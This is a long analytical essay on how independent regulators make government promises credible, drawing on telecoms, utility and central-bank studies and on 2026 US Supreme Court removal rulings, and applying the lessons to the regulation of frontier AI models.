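Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Once a telephone company has laid its cables, a government can break its promise of fair prices, because the company can't take the cables elsewhere. Levy and Spiller found that companies could rely on the promise when there were limits on the regulator's discretion, limits on changing the regulatory system itself, and courts able to enforce both.

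Countries met these conditions in different ways. Chile put its method for setting telephone prices into a statute. Jamaica wrote a guaranteed return into the company's license, which courts could enforce like a contract. British regulators could change a company's license only with its consent or after the competition authority had investigated. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 30, 2026, which ended the shutdown of Fable 5, met none of the three conditions.

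### Why an ally is the wrong choice

Politicians normally delegate to people who share their goals, which political scientists call the ally principle, and keep a closer watch on those who do not. Gilardi (2007) explains in *The Same, But Different* that to make a promise credible, politicians must instead choose a regulator with different goals and supervise it less. An ally of the minister would be tempted to break the promise whenever the minister was, and any power the minister kept to correct the agency could also be used to make it give way.

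Under Executive Order 14409, the president relies on the director of the National Security Agency and other officials he can dismiss. This ordinary delegation brings in expertise and speed, but it gives developers no more assurance than they get from the president himself. An agency that nobody can correct, however, may be lazy, mistaken or too close to the industry, and a government that delegates for the sake of credibility knowingly accepts that risk.

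### Why governments give power away

Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, tested whether governments really create independent regulators to make their promises believable. He began with 33 regulators in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002), which introduced a way to score formal independence from 0 to 1. The score averages five parts: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of money and staff, and its powers. These are some of the questions behind it:

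| Question | Scores 1 | Scores in between | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the head's term? | Over 8 years | 5 years (0.6) | No fixed term |
| When can the head lose the job? | Never | Only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67) | Whenever the appointer likes |
| Who, apart from a court, can overturn decisions? | Nobody | The government, within limits (0.33) | The government, without limits |
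| Who pays for the agency? | The industry, through fees | Both (0.5) | The government |
| Who holds the regulatory powers? | The agency alone | The agency and the government (0.25) | The agency only gives advice |

Britain's telephone regulator scored 0.74 and Germany's medicines regulator 0.21.

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared 106 regulators in 17 West European countries and seven sectors. In 23 cases a ministry regulated directly and scored 0 for formal independence, and no regulator scored above 0.83. Compared with regulators of food, medicines and the environment, regulators of telephones and electricity scored 0.32 higher and regulators of financial markets and competition scored 0.22 higher, after allowing for political differences between countries. Gilardi's explanation is that governments most need credibility when they want private companies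 to invest in assets that cannot be moved or resold. The pattern has exceptions, such as Sweden's medicines regulator, which scored 0.69, and Spain's electricity regulator, which scored 0.44.

Governments have tended to give agencies like medicines regulators less independence than telephone regulators, which is discouraging for AI safety. A regulator of dangerous models would be more like a medicines regulator, yet a developer's safety spending is as hard to recover as the cost of a telephone cable. Governments may have given these agencies less independence because it is easier to notice an investor who stays away than a safeguard that a company never built.

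Gilardi also tested a rival explanation, that governments create independent agencies to bind their successors. A party that expects to lose office can protect its policies by putting them out of the next government's reach. According to one account he quotes, Margaret Thatcher's ministers in Britain wanted independent regulators partly so that a Labour government could not capture them. If this motive matters, independence should rise with the risk that opponents will replace the government, but fall again where parties alternate so quickly that each would mostly be binding itself.

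He found that independence rose with replacement risk up to a point and then fell. His estimates imply a peak at about 0.39 on his measure of risk, which ran from 0.03 to 0.57 across the 17 countries. The downturn was less stable when he changed how he measured the obstacles to passing new laws. He also averaged the risk over 40 years, so he could not tell how worried a government was when it created a particular agency.

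A government's motive for creating a regulator matters to a developer. A regulator that a departing government designed to frustrate its opponents may resist pressure well, but those opponents have a reason to dismantle it once they win. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (2005), which follows 119 regulators over about half a century, Gilardi found that pressure from the European Union and imitation of other countries also helped independent agencies spread. A government that creates an agency because other countries have one may not intend to obey it.

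None of these studies tests whether independence makes promises more believable. Gilardi measured the independence that laws grant agencies, and he thinks informal independence, meaning how free an agency is from political influence in practice, is probably more important.

### Whoever grants independence can take it back

Bennett McCallum made the main objection to all such schemes in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). Other economists had suggested that a government could sign a contract with its central banker that cut the banker's pay when inflation rose. McCallum pointed out that the government would have to enforce this contract, and would be tempted to overlook a breach because it still had the same reason to want surprise inflation. In his view, the contract moves the commitment problem without solving it.

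The objection also applies to a law that makes an agency independent, because the legislature can repeal it. In the AI example, a regulator blocks a model whose release would be worth 50 to society. If the government would lose only 20 by overriding the regulator, in parliamentary time and bad publicity, it does so, and developers expect this. If it would lose 80, the regulator's decision stands. In the emergency case, where a foreign rival's launch makes release worth 100 after subtracting the harm, a loss of 80 no longer deters the government. So delegation helps to the extent that taking power back is harder than breaking the original promise, and it is most likely to fail when the stakes are highest.

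Studies of central banks support this. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage, whose work Gilardi reviews, found that independence lowered inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank gave way to political pressure more easily when the politicians whose consent was needed to curb it agreed with one another.

Gilardi found that before European treaties made central banks more alike, they were more independent in countries where many parties or chambers had to agree to change a law, while regulators were more independent where few had to agree. Gilardi calls this difference a puzzle. Where many must agree, governments may not need an independent regulator because their ordinary laws are already hard to change, but the same reasoning should apply to central banks.

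### What happened when politicians took powers back

If McCallum's objection were a complete account, elected politicians would regularly strip powers from regulators that annoyed them. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022, *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*) looked for this in telecommunications and electricity in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2000 to 2020. In these countries, a simple parliamentary majority, or sometimes a government decree, could change a regulator's powers.

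Politicians have tried to interfere with independent regulators. After electricity prices rose, British ministers brought in a temporary price cap in 2018. Germany exempted Deutsche Telekom, in which the state held more than 40%, from having to open its new network to competitors, taking that decision away from the regulator. Spain merged several regulators into one, following a template that the telephone company Telefónica had commissioned. The merger ended the terms of the telecoms regulator's head and a board member early, without formal dismissal.

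Yet most of these changes did not last. Rangoni and Thatcher list 14 withdrawals or attempted withdrawals that had little effect: governments abandoned three, made four temporary from the start, and reversed seven. Regulators also gained many new powers over the same period.

Rangoni and Thatcher attribute this to pressure from the European Union. European law increasingly required member states to have independent regulators, and the European Commission threatened or took legal action against governments that weakened them. Italy gave back a power over Telecom Italia's network within weeks. One regulatory official told Rangoni and Thatcher that governments worried more about the Commission's legal proceedings than about letters from other regulators. Much of the evidence comes from interviews with regulators and European officials, who have reason to think their institutions matter, but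 the sequence of events in several cases supports the explanation. In Turkey, which is outside the Union, ministers gained authority over regulators' decisions, according to a study they summarize.

These reversals should reassure investors less than their number suggests. Spain returned control of electricity network charges to its regulator in 2019, about two decades after taking it away, and a company that invested in between could not wait that long. There is no record of some other powers being returned, including the Spanish telecoms regulator's control over telephone numbers and its register of operators. Frontier developers plan over months, so returning a power to the regulator years later would have little effect on their safety budgets.

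These governments found it hard to take powers back largely because an authority above them could object. In the United States, only the Constitution, as the courts interpret it, is above Congress and the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court interpreted it in the president's favour.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on dismissal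 was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that Congress had relied on when it created independent agencies.

The ruling covers agencies that carry out the law against private parties by writing binding rules, deciding cases themselves or suing in court. It would almost certainly cover an AI regulator that could block a model. The case concerned only the FTC, but the president can now probably fire members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

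Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. A president who cannot dismiss the officials using that power cannot fairly be held responsible for what they do, which leaves voters with no remedy. Roberts also argued that agencies outside the president's control are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more obedient to Congress. Justice Gorsuch added in a separate opinion that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, seems to have owed his job more to party loyalty than to expertise.

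This is a serious argument about AI as well as trade. Whether hospitals should get a powerful model before criminals can exploit it is partly a choice between values, and experts have no special claim to make that choice for everyone. Rogoff's remedy depends on appointing someone who does not share the public's preferences, which people might object to on democratic grounds. The case for presidential control is weaker for questions of measurement, such as whether a model passed a test.

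Voters can only hold a president to account for decisions they know about, and in 2026 the framework for testing models was secret. Voters also judge a president on every issue at once, and they don't get another vote on a president who has won a second term.

Justice Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. She wrote that companies had arranged their affairs on the understanding that favouritism would not settle every government decision. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that a business out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, only to face a hostile rule from another and prosecution under a third's rules. For a developer worried about hold-up, this means the president can now apply pressure through agencies that have nothing to do with AI.

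The ruling's change from dismissal for cause to dismissal at will lowers an agency's score on Gilardi's scale by only about 0.04, if the questions within each part count equally. Sotomayor explained that the practical effect is larger, because a president who can fire commissioners can also cut short their long terms and get round a rule that seats must go to both parties. This makes those other protections much weaker.

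### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. The Fed's board has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Trump had tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud from before she took office. The Court voted 5 to 4 to let her keep her job while she challenged the dismissal, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond.

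The majority also upheld the limit on dismissal itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), it reasoned that the Fed follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept out of presidential control. The Court did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to remove Cook. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between this reasoning and the ruling on the FTC.

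The exception for the Fed is hard to defend on economic grounds, because governments are tempted to go back on promises in areas other than monetary policy too. But the Court based the exception on history, so a new agency seeking the same protection would have to make a historical case for it.

### What is left for a US AI regulator

Congress could try to create an AI regulator modeled on the Fed, with leaders protected from removal. The Congressional Research Service expects that the Court might look for a precedent from the founding era before accepting another such agency, and it is hard to see what precedent lawyers could offer for AI. Congress could instead give the job to the Fed itself, but Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the Court has not settled how much executive power the Fed may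 hold while its governors keep their protection. Power to license AI models would give the Fed's opponents a stronger argument against that protection than they have now.

Congress can still create a commission whose members the president can dismiss. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can also prescribe the commission's procedures, set a quorum, and require a supermajority for decisions. These rules make it harder for the commission to act, so their effect depends on what happens when it doesn't. A deadlocked commission lets every model through if developers may release models unless it objects, but blocks every model, including the safe ones, if they need its approval.

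Congress could also separate the testing of models from decisions about their release. The Supreme Court has accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and has described investigating and informing as different from enforcing. An independent laboratory could run the tests and report the results to Congress, while officials who answer to the president made the release decisions. A president could still disregard the evidence, but would have to do so in public. Private auditors could do similar work, and no president could dismiss them, but an auditor that the developer chooses and pays would be tempted to favor the developer.

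A detailed statute is harder to change than an executive order and would be closer to what Levy and Spiller found in Chile. If the statute let developers sue when officials refused a model that met the published requirements, federal judges, who hold office for life, could protect the promise to let safe models through. The Court also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, so a tribunal for disputes over AI releases might be lawful.

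Courts would do less to make the threat to block unsafe models credible. The majority repeated the established view that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue violators, so a president could leave a strict statute largely unenforced. Congress can narrow that choice by attaching consequences to a measured result, as it did for failing banks in 1991, if someone reliable does the measuring.

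States have more freedom to create independent agencies, because the FTC ruling rests on the powers of the federal president. A state can create an AI agency whose heads the governor cannot dismiss, if the state's constitution allows it. Such an agency could fine a developer for breaking a state safety law even if the White House objected, unless Congress overrode that law. But it could not promise a careful developer that the model would stay on the market, because it cannot stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one of June 12.

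## What independent regulators have changed in practice

Central banks provide the longest record of what happens when politicians hand over a decision that elections push them to get wrong. If Barro and Gordon were right, countries with independent central banks should have lower inflation than other countries, without higher unemployment.

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using data from 1955 to 1988. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank had higher and more variable inflation, with little benefit to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Alesina and Summers also found little sign that a strict central banker makes output more erratic by cushioning the economy less, as Rogoff's model implied.

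Sixteen countries is a small sample, and many of them had fixed exchange rates until the early 1970s, which left their central banks little room to choose an inflation rate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, some studies of this kind mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, although central banks perform quite differently under each. It adds that the studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation and missed the underlying one.

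### Countries that would have behaved well anyway

Some countries may dislike inflation more than others. Such a country would probably keep prices stable whoever ran its central bank, and it is also more likely to make the bank independent. A comparison between countries would then attribute an effect of public opinion to the law. This selection problem affects every study of delegation, because no government grants independence at random.

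*Declarations Are Not Enough* (Posen, 1995) argued that banks and other financial firms matter most in keeping inflation low, because they lose from inflation and lobby against it. Posen scored 17 OECD countries from 1950 to 1989 on how united these firms were likely to be and how open politics was to their lobbying. A country scored higher if its banks could also deal in securities or insurance, if someone other than the central bank supervised them, if it was a federation, and if its parliament had few parties. Once the analysis included this score, a central bank's legal independence no longer predicted inflation. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower.

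The score is a rough measure. Only two of its parts, federal government and a separate bank supervisor, reliably predicted inflation, and a federation might have low inflation for reasons unrelated to bankers. Posen reasonably argued that an independent central bank could hardly have created these features, but a third factor could still have caused both.

If Posen is right, an AI regulator would lack the kind of support that central banks get from banks, which defend interest rate rises because they want low inflation too. AI developers bear little of the harm that a strict regulator would prevent, and the people who would bear it are scattered. The businesses most likely to support the regulator are those that would suffer from an attack, such as hospitals and insurers. A developer that has already paid for safeguards might join them to make its rivals pay too, much as General Motors supported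 catalytic converters.

Posen also questioned whether independence works by making promises believable. If people trusted an independent central bank to bring inflation down, they would moderate their wage and price demands at once, and inflation would fall without much unemployment. Posen cited three studies, including one of Posen's own, which found that lowering inflation caused at least as much unemployment under independent central banks as under others, and apparently more. Independent banks may control inflation by being strict when needed, whether or not people expected them to be. An AI regulator like this would block careless models without persuading developers to be careful. The public would be safer, but the country would lose useful models that could have been released if developers had added safeguards early.

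*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) dealt with part of the selection problem by comparing countries with their own past. It followed 52 countries from 1972 to 2005 and grouped them by how tightly laws and institutions constrained their leaders. Inflation fell after central bank reform mainly in the group with middling constraints, which included Argentina, Colombia and Turkey. Inflation in this group's reforming countries fell by about 24 percentage points. The paper measured that drop from a sample average of 58% a year, which a few hyperinflations had pulled far above the median of 8%.

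Countries with strong constraints on their leaders gained nothing measurable from central bank independence, because most already had low inflation, as Britain did before it made the Bank of England independent. In countries with weak constraints, leaders could ignore the law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, and President Mugabe's government later produced hyperinflation.

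Acemoglu and colleagues present these results as correlations. In Bolivia and Chile, inflation had begun to fall before the reform, and Argentina had tied its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform. The researchers found that the middle group differed from the most constrained countries, but in many tests they could not distinguish it from the least constrained ones.

They also doubt that time inconsistency explains very high inflation. They think governments in poorer countries print money mainly to pay for favours to supporters, and that a government that loses this tool looks for another, which they call the seesaw effect. In the middle group, government spending rose by about 1% of national income soon after reform and by perhaps 5% in the long run, though this result was less robust than the one for inflation. A US president who lost control of AI releases could likewise pressure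 developers through defence contracts and export controls, both of which the government used against Anthropic in 2026.

The selection problem also applies to ordinary regulators. In *The formal independence of regulatory agencies and Varieties of Capitalism*, Guardiancich and Guidi (2014) found that West European governments gave regulators more legal independence where employers dealt with one another mainly through markets than where employers negotiated through associations. Regulators had the least independence where neither system was dominant. If regulators perform better in a market-led country, its business culture may be part of the reason.

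### Independent on paper

A government that can no longer instruct its central bank can still appoint an ally to run it. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. It rates each governor's independence from the government using career and personal ties, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists.

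Legal protection grew much stronger over the period, but governors did not become more independent. Where the central bank had gained control of interest rates, laws meant to shield the governor from politics were associated with more political appointments. Governments seem to have used appointments to recover some of the influence they had given up by law. They did so less when they were trying to join the European Union or were borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, which fits Rangoni and Thatcher's finding that outside pressure protects regulators.

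Having a central bank governor who was one standard deviation more independent was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a 4.1-point lower chance of a sovereign debt crisis. Ioannidou and colleagues accept that the cause could run the other way, since a government in trouble may be keener to appoint an ally. They therefore also looked at how markets reacted to each appointment, and found that government bonds returned 0.12% more over the 11 days around the announcement when the appointee was one standard deviation more independent.

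The effect on bonds was small, but larger in countries that had no explicit inflation target and did not use the euro. Investors cared less about who got the job when a published target or a treaty limited what that person could do. This is some of the most direct evidence that public rules make outcomes depend less on individual officials.

Presidents can also pressure officials already in office. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016, which show more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 of them and Bill Clinton for 6. Many such contacts are innocent, so Drechsel identified pressure using one episode in late 1971, when Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates ahead of the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's,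 kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, with no clear improvement in output or unemployment.

Drechsel's estimate of the effects of political pressure on the Fed depends heavily on Nixon's pressure, although it was similar when Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's in the 1960s. The method assumes that prices rise at first, because it defines political pressure as something that lowers interest rates and raises prices. Drechsel estimates how large and lasting the rise is, and finds that the economy gains nothing from it. Fed chair Arthur Burns reportedly gave way to Nixon even though a president could legally remove a Fed governor only for cause.

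Some legal protections seem to matter more than others. Posen's speech *When central banks buy bonds* reports that researchers traced the whole link between legal independence and low inflation to two provisions, which determine whether a government can fire the governor without cause and whether it can force the bank to buy its bonds. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the protection against dismissal for the Federal Trade Commission but upheld it for the Fed.

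Researchers disagree about how well legal independence predicts other regulators' independence in practice. Guardiancich and Guidi describe a study by Maggetti of 16 agencies in 10 West European countries, which found that strong legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence from politicians in practice. Hanretty and Koop, who covered 17 countries and seven sectors, found that legal independence did predict actual independence. Both findings can be true if legal independence makes actual independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

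*Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher, 2002) found that politicians rarely interfered with the agencies regulating competition, utilities, media and finance in Britain, France, Germany and Italy from 1990 to 2001. No government formally dismissed a regulator, and only 13% to 17% of regulators left before their terms ended. Senior members of competition authorities stayed for more than five years on average, longer than most ministers. German ministers could allow a merger that the competition authority had banned, but did so only six times between 1973 and 2000.

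This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A regulator who always anticipates what the minister wants will never need to be overruled, and governments can exert influence through budgets or private conversations, which such figures don't capture.

### Investment by utilities

If independence makes promises more believable, companies should be more willing to invest in assets they cannot move. Cambini and Rondi (2017), in *Independent Agencies, Political Interference and Firm Investment*, tested this on 80 listed energy, telecoms, water and transport companies in 15 European Union countries from 1994 to 2004. Most of these countries set up telecoms regulators around 1996 and energy regulators around 1998. Cambini and Rondi could therefore compare a company's investment before and after its regulator was created, using companies without a new regulator as a baseline.

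Across the whole sample, having an independent regulator raised companies' investment rate (yearly investment as a share of capital stock) by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. In sectors that gained a regulator during the period, the increase was 2.4 to 3.3 points, or between a fifth and a third of the average rate of about 11%.

Cambini and Rondi tested whether selection could explain their result. They found no rise in investment in the years just before a regulator was created. They also predicted which countries would create one from features such as the rule of law and the electoral system, and their estimate of the regulator's effect barely changed. That method assumes that the rule of law affects utility investment only through the regulator. Investors might value the rule of law for its own sake, though Cambini and Rondi found no sign of a direct effect. The largest increase, more than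 4 points, was in telecoms, where the new regulators were created just as mobile phones and the internet were spreading rapidly, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

The benefit also depended on the government's political leaning. It was only about 0.5 points under a government of average leaning and disappeared under the most right-wing governments. Cambini and Rondi attribute this to political interference, arguing that a government that wants to cut bureaucracy clashes with the regulator and unsettles investors. But they measured the government's ideology and had no data on whether ministers interfered. Right-wing governments may already have treated companies well, leaving a regulator less to add.

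Cambini and Rondi also summarise earlier work with similar findings. Edwards and Waverman (2006) found that independent regulators limited governments' ability to raise the fees that state-controlled telephone companies charge rivals for connecting calls. A government can easily use those fees to favour its own company. Cubbin and Stern (2005) linked independent regulators to more investment in the electricity industry in developing countries.

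Guasch and colleagues (2008) came closest to measuring whether people keep their promises. They examined 307 transport and water contracts in five Latin American countries between 1989 and 2000, and found that an independent regulator made renegotiation 5% to 7.3% less likely. Cambini and Rondi mainly criticize this earlier literature for not accounting for the fact that governments choose whether and when to create a regulator.

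### Competition, and the missing evidence on safety

Competition authorities do not show the same benefit. *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) used 34 features of the law to score the legal independence of the competition authority in each of 27 European Union countries from 1993 to 2009. It found no significant effect of independence on foreign investment or consumer prices. In theory, a more independent authority should reassure foreign investors that the government will not protect local firms, and should lower prices by deterring cartels.

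The price test is weak, as Guidi recognises. Billions of transactions determine a country's price level, so an authority could break up several cartels without noticeably changing it. Guidi used such indirect outcomes because authorities count investigations differently, and one decision against a multinational may matter more than 20 against small firms. The study therefore cannot show whether independent authorities enforce the law better. The result for foreign investment is more informative, because investors choose between countries and could have favoured those with stronger laws. Guidi suggests they may judge an authority mainly by its behaviour rather than its statute.

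Cambini and Rondi, Guidi and Thatcher all leave out the outcome that matters most for AI, which is whether an independent regulator makes a dangerous product safer. Nuclear power, aviation and medicines are the obvious industries to study, but serious accidents are so rare that a country can go decades without one under a bad regulator. Counting minor incidents instead could mislead, because a stricter regulator tends to uncover more of them.

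The closest available evidence comes from bank supervision, because a bank's capital protects depositors and taxpayers as well as its owners. Agarwal and colleagues' study of American bank examiners and Brown and Dinç's study of bank failures around elections suggest that officials enforce safety more strictly when they face less local or electoral pressure. Neither study compared an independent agency with a ministry, so neither measures the effect of independence itself.

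### Capture by industry

The main drawback of independence is a greater risk of capture by the companies the agency regulates. Companies organise better than the public because there are fewer of them and each has more at stake in each decision. If an independent regulator favours an industry, voters cannot punish it at the next election as they could a minister.

Thatcher collected figures that bear on capture in four countries:

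| | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators who came from the private sector | 22 of 31 | 5 of 19 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 40 |
| Regulators who left for the private sector | 13 of 14 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 16 |
| Mergers blocked by the competition authority, 1990–2000 | 39 of 2,490 | Minister decides | 37 of 15,594 | 5 of 4,171 |
| Court challenges | 27, against all the regulators studied, 1990–2000 | 22, against the telecoms regulator, 1998–2002 | About 2,000, against the telecoms regulator, since 1998 | About 275, against the competition authority, 1990–2001 |

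Britain fits the theory of capture best. Most of its regulators came from business, nearly all of those who left went to the private sector, and companies rarely took the regulators to court. Competition authorities blocked very few mergers in all three countries for which figures are available. Thatcher adds that regulators in the four countries did not try to break up the dominant telephone and energy companies.

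The evidence against capture is also substantial. German companies challenged about 80% of the telecoms regulator's decisions, which they would have had little reason to do if they controlled it. Even a good authority would block few mergers if most were harmless. Britain's competition authority rejected or set conditions on 56 of the 108 mergers it examined in detail, despite its links to business. However, ministers chose which mergers it examined and presumably sent it the most worrying ones.

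The alternative to an independent regulator may be no better. Before these agencies existed, ministers settled most questions privately with the large suppliers. Governments protected national companies from competition and received jobs, or money for their parties, in return. Independent regulators published draft decisions, invited comments and released data on costs and profits. They also gave reasons for their decisions, even in Britain, where the law did not always require it. Thatcher considers this openness the greatest change from delegation. On the six tests, independent regulators did best at publishing criteria and giving reasons, which the US government did badly in its handling of frontier models in 2026.

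A frontier AI regulator would be more exposed to capture than a telephone regulator. A handful of companies have much of the expertise it needs, so it would recruit from them and lose staff to them. It might also depend on them for equipment. US officials already do in part, since Anthropic agreed to reserve computing power for government tests. Keeping the work inside the White House does not solve this problem, since three developers helped edit the framework written there.

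### From telephone cables to AI safeguards

Like the lenders to the English Crown, a telephone company that lays a cable needs only one promise from the government, in its case a fair price afterwards. Let V be what the cable earns if the government keeps its word, c the cost of the cable, and p the chance that the government does keep its word. If the company earns nothing when the government breaks its promise, it invests when

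p × V > c.

An independent regulator can encourage investment simply by raising p.

A developer gains from most safeguards only as far as they raise its chance of approval. If that chance is pₛ with safeguards and pᵤ without them, it pays for them when

(pₛ − pᵤ) × V > c.

Suppose approval is worth 100 to the developer and safeguards cost 30. If officials are unpredictable, a model has a 70% chance of approval with safeguards and a 50% chance without them. Safeguards then add only 20 to the expected value of approval, so the developer leaves them out and expects to earn 50.

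Now suppose that an independent regulator ends arbitrary shutdowns, and both chances rise by 20 points. The developer expects to earn 70 and still has no reason to add safeguards. If the regulator instead approves 90% of models with safeguards and 30% of those without, safeguards are worth 60, so the developer pays for them and expects to earn 60 after their cost. Both regulators would look successful in a study of total investment like Cambini and Rondi's, because both make building models more profitable, but only the second makes the models safer.

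The utility studies therefore support the promise to let careful developers through, but they are less relevant to the threat to stop careless ones. The central bank studies are more relevant to that threat because they concern officials who do something unpopular for the public's benefit. However, inflation figures come out every month, so people can quickly see whether a central bank is doing its job. An AI regulator succeeds when no disaster happens, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether that was due to strict regulation or luck.

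An AI regulator's promise is easier to keep than a promise about a cable's price because it doesn't have to last as long. A cable takes decades to pay for itself, so the price promise has to survive several changes of government. But a frontier model earns its best margins within months of release, so a promise to leave it on the market is useful even if it is credible for only a year or two.

The comparison with utilities works better for some kinds of safety spending than for others. Protecting a model's weights from theft guards the developer's most valuable asset, much as a fence guards a power station, so a developer that trusts the government not to shut it down has more reason to pay for it. Filters that stop customers from using a model to plan an attack mostly benefit other people, and they can drive customers away by blocking harmless requests. A stable business climate is not enough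 to make a developer add these filters. That decision depends largely on whether the regulator would really reject a model without them.

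## The case for flexible discretion when technology moves fast

A regulator that always keeps its commitments may still be committed to a bad rule. Nobody can write the right rule in advance for a capability that hasn't been seen yet, and frontier models now gain such capabilities several times a year. A rule reflects only what was known when it was written, while an official who judges each model as it arrives can use what people have learned since. This argument for discretion would hold even if every official were honest, competent and secure in the job.

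The case for flexible discretion is strongest when people initially know little about a technology, the technology keeps changing, and it might bring extreme harm or benefit. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats these as typical features of emerging technologies. A lawmaker who guesses wrongly about such a technology can do serious damage by being too strict or too lenient.

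Speed also weakens the economic case for rules. In Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, a rule is worth writing when it will apply to many cases, and a rule that lasts only a few months applies to few. Suppose developers make 12 major releases a year, judging a release under a standard costs 4 units more than checking it against a rule, and writing the rule costs 30 units more than writing the standard. A rule that lasts a year saves 48 units, which exceeds the extra 30 spent writing it, but a rule that lasts three months saves only 12.

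### Rules that went out of date

Early rules were meant to identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order asked for reports on models above 10²⁶ operations. A developer knows this number before training starts and officials can check it, so it makes a clear rule, but it is only a proxy for danger. Schuett and colleagues noted that when Biden signed the order, its reporting requirements covered only systems more advanced than any that existed.

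A fixed threshold can become too high for some models and too low for others at the same time. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train will take a tenth of that after a little over three years. It will then fall below the European threshold without being any less dangerous. Meanwhile, developers with growing budgets will train fairly ordinary models that exceed the threshold.

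Developers also found that a model can do better by computing for longer when it answers a question, and a limit on training compute does not count that computation. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that this shift made the AI Act's thresholds and pre-deployment duties "onerous and confusing", and that the EU then needed a code of practice to adjust them. EU lawmakers had already had to change course once, when they added provisions on general-purpose models at the last minute to a law that was first designed to regulate finished applications.

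California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use this example to argue that legislators should let an agency define a frontier model and keep the definition up to date. The $6 million excludes research and earlier training runs, so the full cost was higher, but a threshold that depends on which costs are counted is still weak.

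Earlier drafts of SB 1047 let a regulator update the definition of a covered model. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed sum to give start-ups the assurance they wanted that the law would never reach them. That sum was the first part of the bill to go out of date.

Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide to danger than its training budget, but they become outdated quickly too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, checks whether they can take over simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, according to Axios.

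A rule that used Mythos Preview's abilities as its threshold would have covered one exceptional model in April and a rival's model within weeks. Once most new models cross a threshold, officials can no longer use it to identify the ones that need the closest attention.

This record counts heavily against rules meant to last for years, but less against rules that officials replace often. A regulator could publish a new threshold every quarter and apply each one to models whose training started while it was in force. Developers would still know the requirement while they were spending on safety, although the regulator would have to keep rewriting it. The EU and the 2023 order both allowed officials to revise their thresholds, so the problem was partly that officials were slow to use that power.

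### How much freedom to leave officials

A middle option between a fixed rule and full discretion is to set an outer limit and let officials choose freely within it. Two papers on other subjects show when this is best. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, consider a central bank that knows things about the economy that the public cannot verify, but is tempted to create surprise inflation. They find that the best arrangement is a ceiling on inflation, below which the bank uses its own judgment. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who will be tempted to overspend but may have a genuine need for money that nobody else can observe. Under fairly general conditions, this person should commit to saving a minimum amount and decide freely about the rest.

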